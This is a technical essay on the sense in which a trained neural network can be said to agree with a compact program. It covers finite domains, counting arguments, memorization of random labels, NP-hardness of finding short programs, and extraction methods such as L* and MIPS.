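# Equivalence between trained neural networks and compact programs on finite data

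## Background: what it means for a network and a program to agree

A neural network consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. After training, the weights are fixed, so the network is a mathematical function, which always gives the same output for the same input. A program that takes an input and returns an answer is a function in the same sense. One can therefore ask whether a given network and a given short program are the same function, and on which inputs. The answer depends heavily on what "the same" means, because it can mean several things, some much stronger than others.

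### A network, a rule and a thousand examples

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) also starts from the idea that a network defines a function $f$ from lists of $n$ real numbers to lists of $m$ real numbers. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes how a plain feed-forward network computes this function. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

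A network of this kind with 20 input bits has $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. The first ten bits encode a number *a* and the last ten encode a number *b*, each between 0 and 1,023. The correct label is 1 if *a* exceeds *b* and 0 otherwise. Someone draws 1,000 distinct inputs uniformly at random, labels them correctly, and trains the network until it fits them perfectly, meaning that it gives the right label on all 1,000. These labelled inputs are the dataset. The domain is the full set of inputs that a claim is about, here all 1,048,576, so the dataset covers a little under 0.1% of it.

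Declaring the domain is easy for 20-bit inputs but hard for photographs, because nobody has a formula for the photographs a camera will take. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that most attempts to specify a network's correctness rely on the "data manifold", the distribution of inputs that the network will meet in use.

"The network" also needs a precise definition, because a program extracted from a network can compute a different function. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) studies transformers (the architecture behind current language models) whose design lets researchers convert them into Python code. During training, these models blend several options at each internal choice, and the conversion keeps only one. On an addition task, one half-trained model got 90.50% of complete answers right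 in its blended form, while the Python program extracted from the same checkpoint matched the answer digits 14.16% of the time.

Here, a program is a finite text in a fixed language that a machine can execute, and its description length is the number of bits in that text. Suppose the rule "1 if *a* exceeds *b*, else 0" takes 60 bits in the chosen language. Any length far below the 1,000 bits needed to store the training labels would make the rule a compact program. The language has to be fixed before anyone looks at the network, since otherwise one could invent a language in which a favourite rule takes a single bit.

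Whether a network agrees with some program is a trivial question unless the program must be compact, because the network is already a program. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, concedes that a network's full sequence of matrices counts as a formal description of what it computes, but argues that the description is uninformative. For example, a network with 20 inputs, one hidden layer of 64 units and one output has 1,409 weights and constants, or about 45,000 bits at 32 bits each, and listing them explains very little. Seiller therefore asks for a succinct algorithm, one whose size is a vanishing fraction of the program's size as programs grow. A counting argument shows that the share of programs with such an algorithm tends to zero. That result is about arbitrarily picked programs, which trained networks are not.

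Converting a program into a network is easier than recovering a program from a network. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) gives an explicit method that, for any program in a simple language and any bound *N*, constructs a ReLU network that agrees with the program on every input whose entries lie between 1 and *N*.

A specification is a formal statement of what a system must do. Verifiers usually write it as a precondition on inputs and a postcondition on outputs: for every $x$, if $P(x)$ holds, then $Q(f(x))$ holds. In the example, the precondition is that $x$ is a string of 20 bits, and the postcondition is that the output is 1 exactly when *a* exceeds *b*. Meeting a specification is different from agreeing with a program. If the network wrongly outputs 1 for some input where *a* equals *b*, a program that agrees with it must also output 1 there, so both violate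 the specification.

### Four claims

Suppose someone hands over the 60-bit rule and announces that this is what the network computes. That could mean any of four things.

The least demanding kind of agreement is agreement on data, where the network and program give the same output on every input in some finite dataset. Checking this on the training set takes 1,000 runs of each, and one input with different outputs refutes it. If the network fits the training set perfectly, any program that returns the right training labels passes, including a lookup table. Adding fresh test examples gives better evidence, but the claim still covers only the inputs in the dataset. One of the programs that Lee and colleagues trained had to label each symbol in a sequence with the number of times it occurs. It scored 100% on its sampled test set. A solver, meaning software that either finds a solution to a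 formula or proves that none exists, then found an input that the program got wrong. The input was seven copies of the symbol 4, well within the symbols and lengths allowed in training, and the program returned six at every position. Its counting step had correctly reached seven, but no training example had needed the answer seven, so the final step could not output that label.

A network and a program are equivalent on a finite declared domain if they give the same output on every input in it. In the counting task, the domain was all 335,922 sequences of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. A second model with the same configuration got 42 of them wrong, about one in 8,000. A test of 1,000 sequences drawn uniformly from that domain would miss all 42 errors about 88% of the time. After Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts and retrained, all five new models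 answered every sequence correctly. They compared models with the task rather than a network with a program, but a sampled test can miss disagreements in either case.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, writes the claim out for a circuit, which is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers credit with one task:

$$\forall x \in D,\quad d(C, x) = P(x)$$

Here $D$ is the finite domain, $C$ the circuit, $P$ the program, and $d$ picks whichever of a few candidate answers the circuit scores highest. The claim is false if the two sides differ on any $x$ in $D$, but inputs outside $D$ cannot refute it. Somani writes, "The domain is part of the claim." The choice of candidate answers is also part of it. In one task, the only candidates for what comes next are a single and a double quotation mark, so a proof about that task doesn't cover the rest of the vocabulary.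 The proofs also concern a circuit computed in exact fractions, whereas real software rounds. An input on which rounding changes the answer would refute a claim about the running software, but not the theorem.

An infinite domain rules out going case by case. One way to get such a domain is to let inputs be real numbers, so that the claim covers a continuous region. The comparison network will happily accept 0.3 in place of a bit and return something; the rule "*a* exceeds *b*" gives no answer there until somebody extends it. Teuber and colleagues define two versions of equivalence over a region $X$. Under ε-equivalence, the outputs of $f_1$ and $f_2$ differ by less than a chosen ε at every point:

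$$\forall x \in X,\quad \lVert f_1(x) - f_2(x) \rVert_p < \varepsilon$$

Under Top-1 equivalence, both networks must rank the same class highest at every point in the input region, so a single point where their top classes differ refutes the claim. The definitions compare two networks, typically an original and a trimmed copy, but a program that works on lists of real numbers could replace either one. For ReLU networks, both equivalence problems are coNP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check once found, but no known method can quickly prove in every case that none exists.

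The domain also becomes infinite if inputs can have any length. A network with 20 input slots cannot accept a twenty-first bit, so the natural candidate is a recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and carries an internal state forward. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) compare recurrent ReLU networks that assign a weight to every string with probabilistic finite-state machines, programs that also weight every string but have a fixed number of internal states. They prove that equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the correct verdict for every such pair, though someone could still prove equivalence for one particular network and machine. Finding a string with different weights disproves equivalence, but failing to find one, however long the search, does not prove it.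 They also show that the problem is EXP-hard when the comparison is restricted to a finite set of strings, which makes it at least as hard as anything a computer can solve in exponential time.

Everything so far concerns outputs, but the remaining claim is that the program's steps match what happens inside the network. To compare two ten-bit numbers, a program can scan from the leading bits and stop at the first place where *a* and *b* differ, or it can subtract *b* from *a* and look at the sign. Both methods give the same answer on all 1,048,576 inputs, so checking the network's output on every input cannot show which method it uses, if it uses either. Seiller makes a related point with Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor, which textbooks present with either remainders or repeated subtraction.

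A claim about mechanism includes a statement of where the network stores the program's intermediate values, and refuting the claim requires intervening there. An experimenter overwrites that part of the network's state with the state a different input would have produced, makes the corresponding change in the program, and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ, the proposed match is wrong, even if the network and program agree on every ordinary input.

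More than one match can pass the intervention test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, and searched it exhaustively. They found 85 different circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. They also tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of placing the algorithms' intermediate values inside the network that passed the intervention test perfectly. These included placements for both algorithms. They admit that larger networks might behave differently, but argue that anyone who thinks so has to show it.

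### How many functions fit the data

Back to the comparison network, and to how little the perfect fit pins down. A function on the domain assigns 0 or 1 to each of 1,048,576 inputs. The training data fixes 1,000 of those values and leaves the other 1,047,576 free. The number of functions that fit the data perfectly is therefore

$$2^{1{,}048{,}576 - 1{,}000} = 2^{1{,}047{,}576}$$

which has 315,352 decimal digits. The rule "*a* exceeds *b*" is one of them. Nearly all the rest are useless as guides to it: pick one at random and it will almost certainly agree with the rule on between 49.8% and 50.2% of the unseen inputs, like a run of coin flips.

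Some of the rivals are sensible, however. For example, "*a* is at least *b*" differs from the intended rule only on the 1,024 ties, and a random draw of 1,000 inputs has about a 38% chance of containing no ties. In that case, both rules are short and fit the data, so there is no basis in the data for preferring either.

So if a trained network does well on unseen inputs, something other than the fit must explain it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied a case small enough to analyse. There are 128 possible 7-bit inputs, and they trained networks on 64 of them. That leaves $2^{64}$ functions, about 2 × 10¹⁹, that fit. A learner that picks among these uniformly does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Trained networks did far better when the target function was simple. Mingard and colleagues suggest that a network with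 random weights is much more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one, and that this bias carries over to trained networks. They tested this with a type of network in which a wider spread of initial weights weakens the bias. Performance on simple targets got worse with a wider spread, as their explanation predicts. On very complex targets, the networks did badly whatever the spread.

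This gives a reason to expect that the comparison network computes a simple function, such as a 60-bit rule. But it describes tendencies across many training runs, so it doesn't prove that this particular network computes a simple function, or that the function is the intended one rather than a similar one that handles ties the opposite way.

### Who needs the answer

People who want to understand how a network works need a program that matches its mechanism. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into "human-understandable algorithms". A program that only reproduces the outputs might be a helpful summary, but it would not be a translation of those computations.

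People who want to prove something about a network don't need that, provided they get equivalence on the whole domain. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that the strength of neural networks is in learning algorithms rather than running them. Once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code could run it just as well and would be much easier to verify. They propose extracting the code, proving that it meets a specification, and deploying it in place of the network. Work on actual networks is still far from this. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), in a short survey of program recovery and provable circuit discovery, reports that the proof-based methods still operate on small models because they are hard to scale to modern transformers.

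Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest a benchmark in which researchers receive only a network trained on lists sorted by a known algorithm, such as Quicksort, and try to recover "the algorithm or an equivalent one". An equivalent algorithm is enough for someone proving a theorem, but it would mislead someone trying to understand how the network sorts, because a different sorting method returns exactly the same lists.

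## What a perfect fit proves by itself

Every network that perfectly fits its training data agrees with some program on that data. Anyone can write two such programs without learning anything about the task.

One program that fits the data perfectly is a lookup table. For the comparison network, each entry holds a 20-bit input and its label, so the 1,000 entries take 21,000 bits, plus a little code to search them. Suppose the program returns 0 for any input that isn't in the table. Since *a* exceeds *b* on 523,776 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs, that default is right about half the time.

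Most of those bits store inputs, which a program can avoid by using a hash function, a fixed recipe that scrambles each 20-bit input into 1,010 random-looking bits. The program also stores a string of 1,010 bits. To label an input, it counts the positions where the scrambled input and the stored string both have a 1, and returns 1 if the count is odd. Each training example therefore gives one linear equation in the stored bits, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds a string that fits all the examples more than 99.9% of the time, and if it fails, one can try another hash function. The resulting program takes about one bit per label, plus the code for the hash, and is no more accurate than chance on unseen inputs.

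The other trivial program is the network itself, with its weights written into the code as constants. With 64 hidden units, the program takes about 45,000 bits, more than twice as many as the lookup table. But it agrees with the network on all 1,048,576 inputs, provided the code rounds numbers the way the network's software does, whereas the table covers only the data.

None of these programs is compact, because storing the labels alone would cost only 1,000 bits.

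### Theorems that turn networks into programs

Some published equivalence theorems formalize the idea of writing the weights out as code. Antić (2024), in *Neural Logic Programs and Neural Nets*, proves that "every neural net is equivalent to a minimalist neural program", for networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1. The proof writes one rule per neuron. Each rule lists the neurons that feed into that neuron, with their original weights, and fires when the weighted sum reaches the neuron's threshold. Drawing the dependencies between the rules as arrows gives the original network back. "Minimalist" means that the program has at most one rule for each neuron, so it can still be long. A version of the comparison network built from such neurons, with 64 in the hidden layer and one at the output, becomes 65 rules containing the same 1,409 numbers as before (1,344 weights and 65 thresholds).

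The translation does give a short program if the network is small. A single neuron can compare *a* and *b*. If the bits of *a* have weights 512, 256 and so on down to 1, and the bits of *b* have the negatives of those weights, the weighted sum is *a* − *b*. With a threshold of 1, the neuron fires exactly when *a* exceeds *b*. This network becomes one rule with 20 weights, which takes roughly 230 bits. If the 65-neuron network has learned the comparison rule, it computes the same function as the single neuron, but the translation has no step that would reduce its 65 rules to one.

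The theorem also does not cover the networks that people usually train. Antić notes that the proof depends on neurons outputting only 0 or 1, and that backpropagation, the standard way to train a network, works only when neurons can take other values. Extending the theorem to these networks would need a weighted kind of logic program.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) translates a network into a program that can be shorter than the network, because it leaves out the zero weights. The translation applies to looped transformers, which run the same block of layers repeatedly, with weights limited to a fixed grid of values. The program consists of a fixed-size simulator and a list of the non-zero weights, each with its address in the network. For *n* non-zero weights, its length is at most about $n \log_2 n$ bits, plus a term proportional to *n*. A huge network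 whose weights are nearly all zero therefore has a short program, but the translation doesn't shorten a dense network.

Musat also goes in the other direction, building a network of matching size from any program. Together the two constructions give

$$\min_{F_\theta = f} \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p} \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

$K(f)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the function $f$, the length of the shortest program that computes it. The numerator on the left is the sum of the weights' magnitudes, each raised to the power $p$, and $\delta$ is the spacing of the grid. The symbol ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows. So a function with a short program has a network with small weights, and vice versa.

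Weight decay, the common practice of shrinking weights during training, does not guarantee that the trained network has a short program. The minimum on the left ranges over every network that computes $f$, and training may stop far from the best of them. Musat therefore claims the link only for the global optimum of training.

Seiller's proposal that only succinct algorithms count rules out a translation that copies every weight. Seiller deliberately leaves open how succinct an algorithm must be, which is fine for a theorem about ever larger programs but makes the proposal hard to apply to a single network. With sizes measured in bits, a limit of $\sqrt{n}$ for an *n*-bit program allows an algorithm of about 212 bits for the 45,000-bit network, while a limit of $n/\log_2 n$ allows about 2,900.

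Being shorter than the network is also an easy test for a program to pass. The 1,010-bit store contains only the labels, and it is about a forty-fifth of the network's length. Seiller can exclude it on other grounds, because the proposal requires the network to implement the algorithm step by step and treats having such an algorithm as a strong form of explainability. Someone who only wants matching outputs has no such requirement, so it makes more sense to compare the program's length with the number of bits needed to store the labels.

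### How many labellings have a short program

If a network fits the data perfectly, a compact program agrees with it on that data exactly when the program reproduces the labels. The same programs therefore agree with every network that fits the data perfectly.

Counting shows how rarely the answer is yes for arbitrary labels. Fix the 1,000 inputs and the programming language. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to label the inputs. Each program produces at most one of these labellings, and there are only $2^{980} - 1$ strings of fewer than 980 bits. So the share of labellings with a program that short is at most

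$$\frac{2^{980} - 1}{2^{1000}} < 2^{-20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

Fewer than one labelling in a million can be compressed by even 2%. Every further bit saved halves the bound, so fewer than one labelling in $2^{500}$ has a program under 500 bits. In a different programming language, different labellings would have short programs, but the bound would be no higher. The comparison labels are a rare exception because a 60-bit rule produces them.

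This count covers all possible labellings, and nobody collects data by drawing labels from that set. The count would also matter little if networks could fit only the exceptional labellings, because a perfect fit would then prove that a short program exists. An experiment can check whether networks fit the others too.

### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the true labels of the training images with random ones and trained standard image classifiers as usual. CIFAR10, their smaller dataset, has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so guessing gets 10% right. When trained on the true labels without weight decay or artificially varied copies of the images, all four networks fitted the labels perfectly.

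| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Training on random labels required no change to the training settings and took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. The networks also fitted images of pure noise, and began to fit them sooner than real images with random labels, perhaps because noise images are further apart. On ImageNet, with about a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels.

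If the labels are truly random, 50,000 of them with ten options each carry about 166,000 bits. By the counting argument, the probability that any program more than 20 bits shorter than that reproduces them is less than one in a million. The small Inception network fit the labels perfectly even though almost certainly no compact program reproduces them. It had ample room to store them, since its 1,649,402 parameters hold about 53 million bits at 32 bits each.

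Zhang and colleagues also randomized only some of the labels, in varying proportions. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every proportion, while test error rose steadily as the proportion grew, towards the 90% expected from random guessing. Training accuracy was the same whether the labels had a lot of structure, a little, or none, so it can't measure structure.

These networks were trained without weight decay. When weight decay was added to push them towards simplicity, Inception and the plain networks still fitted the random CIFAR10 labels perfectly, but AlexNet failed to converge on them. Regularization can evidently stop some networks from memorizing, but it does not do so reliably.

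*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why networks' ability to fit random labels troubled the classical theory of learning. That theory attributes good performance on new data to the simplicity of the functions a network can represent. But networks trained on random labels reached a training error close to zero, and no simple function fits such labels. An inability to fit other labels therefore can't explain why networks do well on real ones. Whether training still favours short programs is a separate question about unseen inputs.

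### What memorization costs

The networks in the experiments had far more parameters than there were examples, but theorems show how small a network can be and still fit any labels. Zhang and colleagues construct one with a single hidden layer and $2n + d$ parameters for *n* examples with *d* input numbers each. For the comparison data, that is 2,020 parameters.

The 20 input weights can turn each string of bits into a single integer, so that the 1,000 inputs sit at different points on a line. Each hidden unit outputs zero up to some position on the line and rises from there. If one such position sits just before each point, choosing the outgoing weights from left to right lets each new unit set the label of the next point without changing the earlier ones. This uses 1,000 positions and 1,000 outgoing weights, and it works even if the labels follow no pattern.

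A second hidden layer reduces the number of units needed to fit a dataset. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, prove that two hidden layers of about $2\sqrt{N}$ units each can fit any *N* distinct points. By their exact condition, two layers of 64 units are enough for any labelling of 1,000 inputs. A single hidden layer of 64 units cannot fit every dataset of 1,000 points, but the theorem behind this allows arbitrary real inputs, so it doesn't show that the layer would fail on strings of 20 bits. The two-layer network has few units but 5,569 weights and constants, and Yun and colleagues stress that their construction still uses more than *N* connections.

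A network can also fit every example with fewer parameters than examples. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, fit *N* points with a number of parameters that grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$, as long as the points keep a minimum distance from one another, as distinct strings of bits always do. Their network is only 12 units wide but very deep, and a few of its weights are enormous.

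The construction again places the inputs on a line, then divides them into about $\sqrt{N \log N}$ groups, which is about 100 groups of ten for the comparison data. For each group, one weight stores the ten labels as a string of digits, and another stores the ten positions in the same way. Given an input, the network selects the two weights for its group, extracts the positions one by one until it finds a match, and reads the label stored in the corresponding place. The network is still a lookup table, with about 21,000 bits (20 per position and one per label) stored in about 200 very long weights.

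The packing saves parameters, but it cannot save bits below a certain level. Vardi and colleagues prove this by writing the network down. Each of its *W* weights takes *B* bits for its value and at most $2\log_2 W$ bits to say which two neurons it connects. To be able to fit all $2^N$ labellings of *N* inputs, a design must allow at least $2^N$ different networks, so up to a constant factor

$$W\,(B + 2\log_2 W) \;\geq\; N$$

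The same counting argument applies to the network as to the program. Fitting *N* points with about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters requires weights of about $\sqrt{N}$ bits, which makes the network hard to implement on a machine with finite precision. A low parameter count therefore isn't evidence of a compact program unless the bits per weight are also counted.

A low parameter count also does not make a network good on new inputs. *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) shows that for almost any data distribution in the class it studies, some network with about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters fits the sample and fails to generalize. Limiting the width is worse, because for any fixed width there are distributions on which every memorizing network of that width has at most 51% accuracy on new inputs, however much data it has fitted.

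More encouragingly, Yu and colleagues show that for each distribution in their class, a fixed number of parameters $N_D$ is enough to fit a sample of any size. Once the sample size reaches the order of $N_D^2 \ln N_D$, every network that fits the sample with at most $N_D$ parameters generalizes. This is close to what one would hope for from a compact program, since the network's size stays fixed as the data grows. However, they also prove that no algorithm can construct such networks in polynomial time unless P = NP, which would mean that many problems that look intractable have fast solutions.

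### Why the shortest program is hard to find

The search for short programs faces the same kind of obstacle. In the most general case, no algorithm can take an arbitrary dataset and return the length of the shortest program that reproduces its labels.

Suppose such an algorithm existed and took 5,000 bits. A program could then use it to go through ever larger datasets in a fixed order, stop at the first whose labels need a program of more than 10,000 bits, and output those labels. Such a dataset exists by the counting argument. But this program consists of the 5,000-bit algorithm and a short loop, so it produces the labels in well under 10,000 bits. This is a contradiction, so the algorithm cannot exist.

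This rules out a single method that works for every dataset. Someone may still find a short program for a particular dataset, and checking a candidate takes only one run per example. Proving that no shorter program exists is harder, because some shorter candidates run forever and there is no general method for identifying which ones.

A limit on running time removes that difficulty, but the search remains enormous because there are already about $10^{18}$ strings of 60 bits. For several kinds of program, there is probably no shortcut. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that the problem is NP-hard for finite-state machines. In that case, the input is a list of strings marked "accept" or "reject" and a number *k*, and the task is to decide whether some machine with at most *k* states classifies every string as marked. A fast algorithm for this would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, which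 most computer scientists consider impossible.

For general programs, the question stayed open for three decades, until Hirahara (2022) answered it in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. Given a set of labelled examples, a size limit and a time limit, the task is to decide whether a program within both limits gives every example its label. Hirahara proves this NP-hard under randomized reductions, meaning that the conversion from other hard problems uses coin flips. Even a rough answer is hard to get, because the proof covers the problem of distinguishing the case where an efficient program of size *s* labels everything correctly from the case where programs somewhat longer than *s* barely beat guessing, however long they run.

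The proof uses labels that depend only on whether a certain set of input bits contains an odd number of 1s. Gaussian elimination quickly finds a set that fits the data, but it is hard to decide whether a much shorter program could describe that set.

Hirahara's other main result is about truth tables, which list every possible input with its label, when some of the labels are missing. The comparison data is such a table, with labels for 1,000 of its 1,048,576 rows. Deciding whether some logic circuit of a given size gets all the labelled rows right is also NP-hard under randomized reductions. (A logic circuit is made of AND, OR and NOT gates, and is unrelated to the subsets of a network that interpretability researchers call circuits.) *Partial Minimum Branching Program Size Problem is ETH-hard* (2024) proves a similar result for branching programs, which test one input bit at a time and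 jump according to the result. Finding the size of the smallest branching program that fits the labelled rows takes more than polynomial time, assuming that certain logic puzzles can't be solved essentially faster than by exponential search.

Running the comparison network on all 1,048,576 inputs gives a complete table, and it is less settled how hard it is to find the smallest logic circuit for a complete table. As of June 2026, Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) still list proving this problem NP-hard as a major open problem in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*. They credit Hirahara and Ilango with a 2025 proof for an approximate version, which relies on several strong unproved assumptions. Their own proof needs only two such assumptions, but it covers a variant in which the input is a small device that generates the table's rows in scrambled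 order.

That leaves little hope of an easy method, because Goldberg and colleagues also recall that a fast algorithm for complete tables would break functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which are basic to cryptography. For example, suppose each label is one bit of the result of encrypting its input with a standard cipher and a secret key. A program of perhaps 10,000 bits, containing the cipher and the key, then reproduces the labels of all 1,048,576 inputs. Without the key, the labels look random, and cryptographers design ciphers so that no practical method can tell that they aren't. A long, unsuccessful search for a compact program is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

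These hardness results concern the worst case as inputs grow without limit, so they don't imply that any particular dataset is difficult. The comparison data isn't difficult, since a person may well guess the rule from a few dozen examples.

### When a compact program exists

A compact program agrees with a perfectly fitted network on the data if and only if the labels have a short description. We can't tell from the fit alone whether such a program exists, so someone has to produce it.

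When somebody finds a short program that fits every label, as with the 60-bit rule, the fit is strong evidence that the labels aren't random. There are fewer than $2^{61}$ programs of at most 60 bits, so if the labels had been coin flips, the probability that any of them fitted would have been below $2^{-939}$. Even a search through all of them would almost certainly have found no match. But a match on the training data doesn't settle what the network does elsewhere, as the rival rule for ties showed.

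The theorems of Gold and Hirahara concern finding a short program from labelled examples. Someone with access to the trained network also has its weights and internal states, and can run it on any input to get a label. This may make a short program much easier to find.

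## Extracting a candidate program from a trained network

Having the network makes it easier to find a program. If the training data for the comparison task contains no ties, a single run of the network on an input where *a* equals *b* can decide between "*a* exceeds *b*" and "*a* is at least *b*". With *b* fixed at 600, about ten runs of binary search find the smallest *a* that makes the output 1, provided the output switches only once as *a* increases. If the answer is 601, and the same search with *b* at 75 gives 76, most people will guess that the rule is "*a* exceeds *b*".

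Querying the network this way treats it as a black box, so the method works for any architecture, even if the weights are secret. But someone has to know which inputs to query, and if the network departs from its usual rule on only 40 inputs out of a million, the queries will probably never reveal it.

The weights and internal states provide much more information than inputs and outputs alone, because they contain any intermediate results the network computes. But they are unlabeled lists of real numbers, so a method for reading them has to assume some form for the program's variables, such as bits or whole numbers. The method fails when the network stores the variables in a different form.

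One can also restrict the network before training so that each part can only perform operations that translate into a line of code. Extracting the program is then almost mechanical, but the restrictions can make training harder, and the method doesn't work on an ordinary network that has already been trained.

### Learning a finite-state machine from queries

Gold's hardness result for finite-state machines applies to a fixed list of labelled strings. Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that the difficulty disappears if the learner can choose the strings. Her algorithm, L*, uses two kinds of query. The first checks whether the target accepts a given string. The second checks whether a proposed machine is right and, if it is wrong, returns a counterexample, which is a string on which the machine and the target differ.

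Suppose the target is a recurrent network that accepts a string of bits when the number of 1s is a multiple of four. The learner starts with short strings and finds that the network accepts the empty string and "0" but rejects "1", "10" and "11". It assumes that two strings lead to the same state until some continuation separates them, so it groups the three rejected strings together and proposes a two-state machine that accepts only strings without 1s. The string "1111" is a counterexample, and the learner now tries its endings as continuations. The network accepts "1" followed by "111" but rejects "11" followed by "111", so "1" and "11" must lead to different states. A few more queries produce the correct four-state machine. Each counterexample adds at least one state, so the learner needs at most *n* − 1 counterexamples for a target with *n* states.

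A network can label individual strings, but running it can't confirm that a proposed machine matches it on every string. In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav found a practical substitute for this check. They divided the space of the network's hidden states into a few regions and treated each region as one state of a second, rougher machine. When this machine and the learner's machine classify a string differently, running the network on that string shows which of them is wrong. If the learner's machine is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the rougher machine is wrong, one of its regions combines states that behave differently, and the method splits that region. The process stops when the two machines agree or time runs out. For some networks with perfect test scores, the search found short strings that the network misclassified.

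The two machines can agree with each other and still differ from the network, since both could miss the same exception. The method also needs a target with few states. If a network tracks how deeply brackets are nested, with no limit on depth, no finite machine can match it, and the extracted machine keeps growing until someone stops the extraction.

### From hidden states to Python

A finite-state machine can have a short description even when it has many states. For example, a machine that remembers the last five numbers has an enormous transition table, but a program for it needs only five variables. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called MIPS that looks for the variables and the formulas that update them.

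For example, a recurrent version of the comparison network reads the two numbers, *a* and *b*, one column at a time, from the last bits to the first. A program that does this comparison needs to store one bit, *s*, which starts at 0. If the two bits in a column differ, *s* takes the value of *a*'s bit. Otherwise, *s* doesn't change. After ten columns, *s* is 1 exactly when *a* exceeds *b*.

MIPS first searches for the smallest recurrent network that does the task perfectly on test data. The search space contains about 75 million combinations of five size settings. MIPS trains five networks at each size from different random starting points, increasing the size until one succeeds, and then works back down to find the smallest. The published results are therefore for networks trained specially for extraction, and don't show how well the later steps would work on a network that someone else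 had trained.

MIPS next simplifies the weights. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, because one can stretch or rotate the hidden state and undo the change wherever the network uses it. MIPS picks a setting in which the parts of the hidden state interact as little as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. For the task of adding up the last five numbers, the program extracted without this step had starting values such as 198, −11 and 483, and update rules that mixed all the variables. With this step, each variable takes the previous value of its neighbour, and the output is the sum of all five.

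MIPS then records the hidden state at every step of every training example. In a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, as expected if the network stores two bits, the output digit and the carry. The comparison network should have two clusters, for *s* = 0 and *s* = 1. When a network stores whole numbers, the states form a grid, and MIPS computes the grid's spacing. For example, if a one-dimensional hidden state takes the values 0.4, 2.9 and 7.9, all the gaps are multiples of 2.5, so the values stand for 0, 1 and 3.

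Once every state has a label, a lookup table can replace the network's update step. For the comparison network, the table has eight rows, one for each combination of *s* and the two incoming bits, and each row gives the next value of *s*. The table, the starting state and the output rule together form a finite-state machine.

The last step replaces the table with formulas. For bits, MIPS can always write a formula that lists the rows with output 1. If the output depends only on how many of the inputs are 1, it also tries a formula based on their sum, and it keeps the shorter one. In the addition task, with carry $c$ and incoming bits $x$ and $y$, this gave

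$$\text{digit} = c \oplus x \oplus y, \qquad \text{next carry} = [\,c + x + y > 1\,]$$

where ⊕ is XOR and the square brackets stand for 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the method for binary addition that textbooks call a ripple-carry adder. The comparison rule has no such formula in the plain sum, because a 1 in *b* counts against *a*, so MIPS would have to list the four rows in which the next *s* is 1. For whole numbers, MIPS first tries a linear formula with rounded coefficients, then a brute-force search over combinations of a few arithmetic operations. It finishes by inserting the formulas into a template for a Python loop.

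To match clusters to strings of bits, MIPS tries every assignment and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. This step can't scale, because there are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that turn one or two lists of numbers into a new list. It produced a fully correct program for 32 of them. They gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model in January 2024, which solved 30. Both methods solved 19 tasks, MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved the other 19. The conditions were unequal. GPT-4 Turbo was given one example, a list of ten inputs with ten outputs, and three attempts, while MIPS used a network trained on batches of 4,096 examples for at least 10,000 steps. Luck probably also played a part, since GPT-4 Turbo solved the tasks of summing the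 last four, five, six and seven numbers but not the last two or three. Michaud and colleagues say only that the methods complement each other, and language models have improved a lot since then.

In some of the networks where MIPS failed, the hidden states almost formed a grid, but noise put the wrong whole number in a few rows of the table, so no simple formula fitted. This happened with the difference between two absolute values, although a person could see the rule in the same table. Other networks didn't store discrete values. The network trained to report which number had occurred most often used continuous quantities, which MIPS can't represent. MIPS also failed on addition in every base from 3 to 7 and on running totals modulo 4 to 8, though it succeeded in base 2 and modulo 3.

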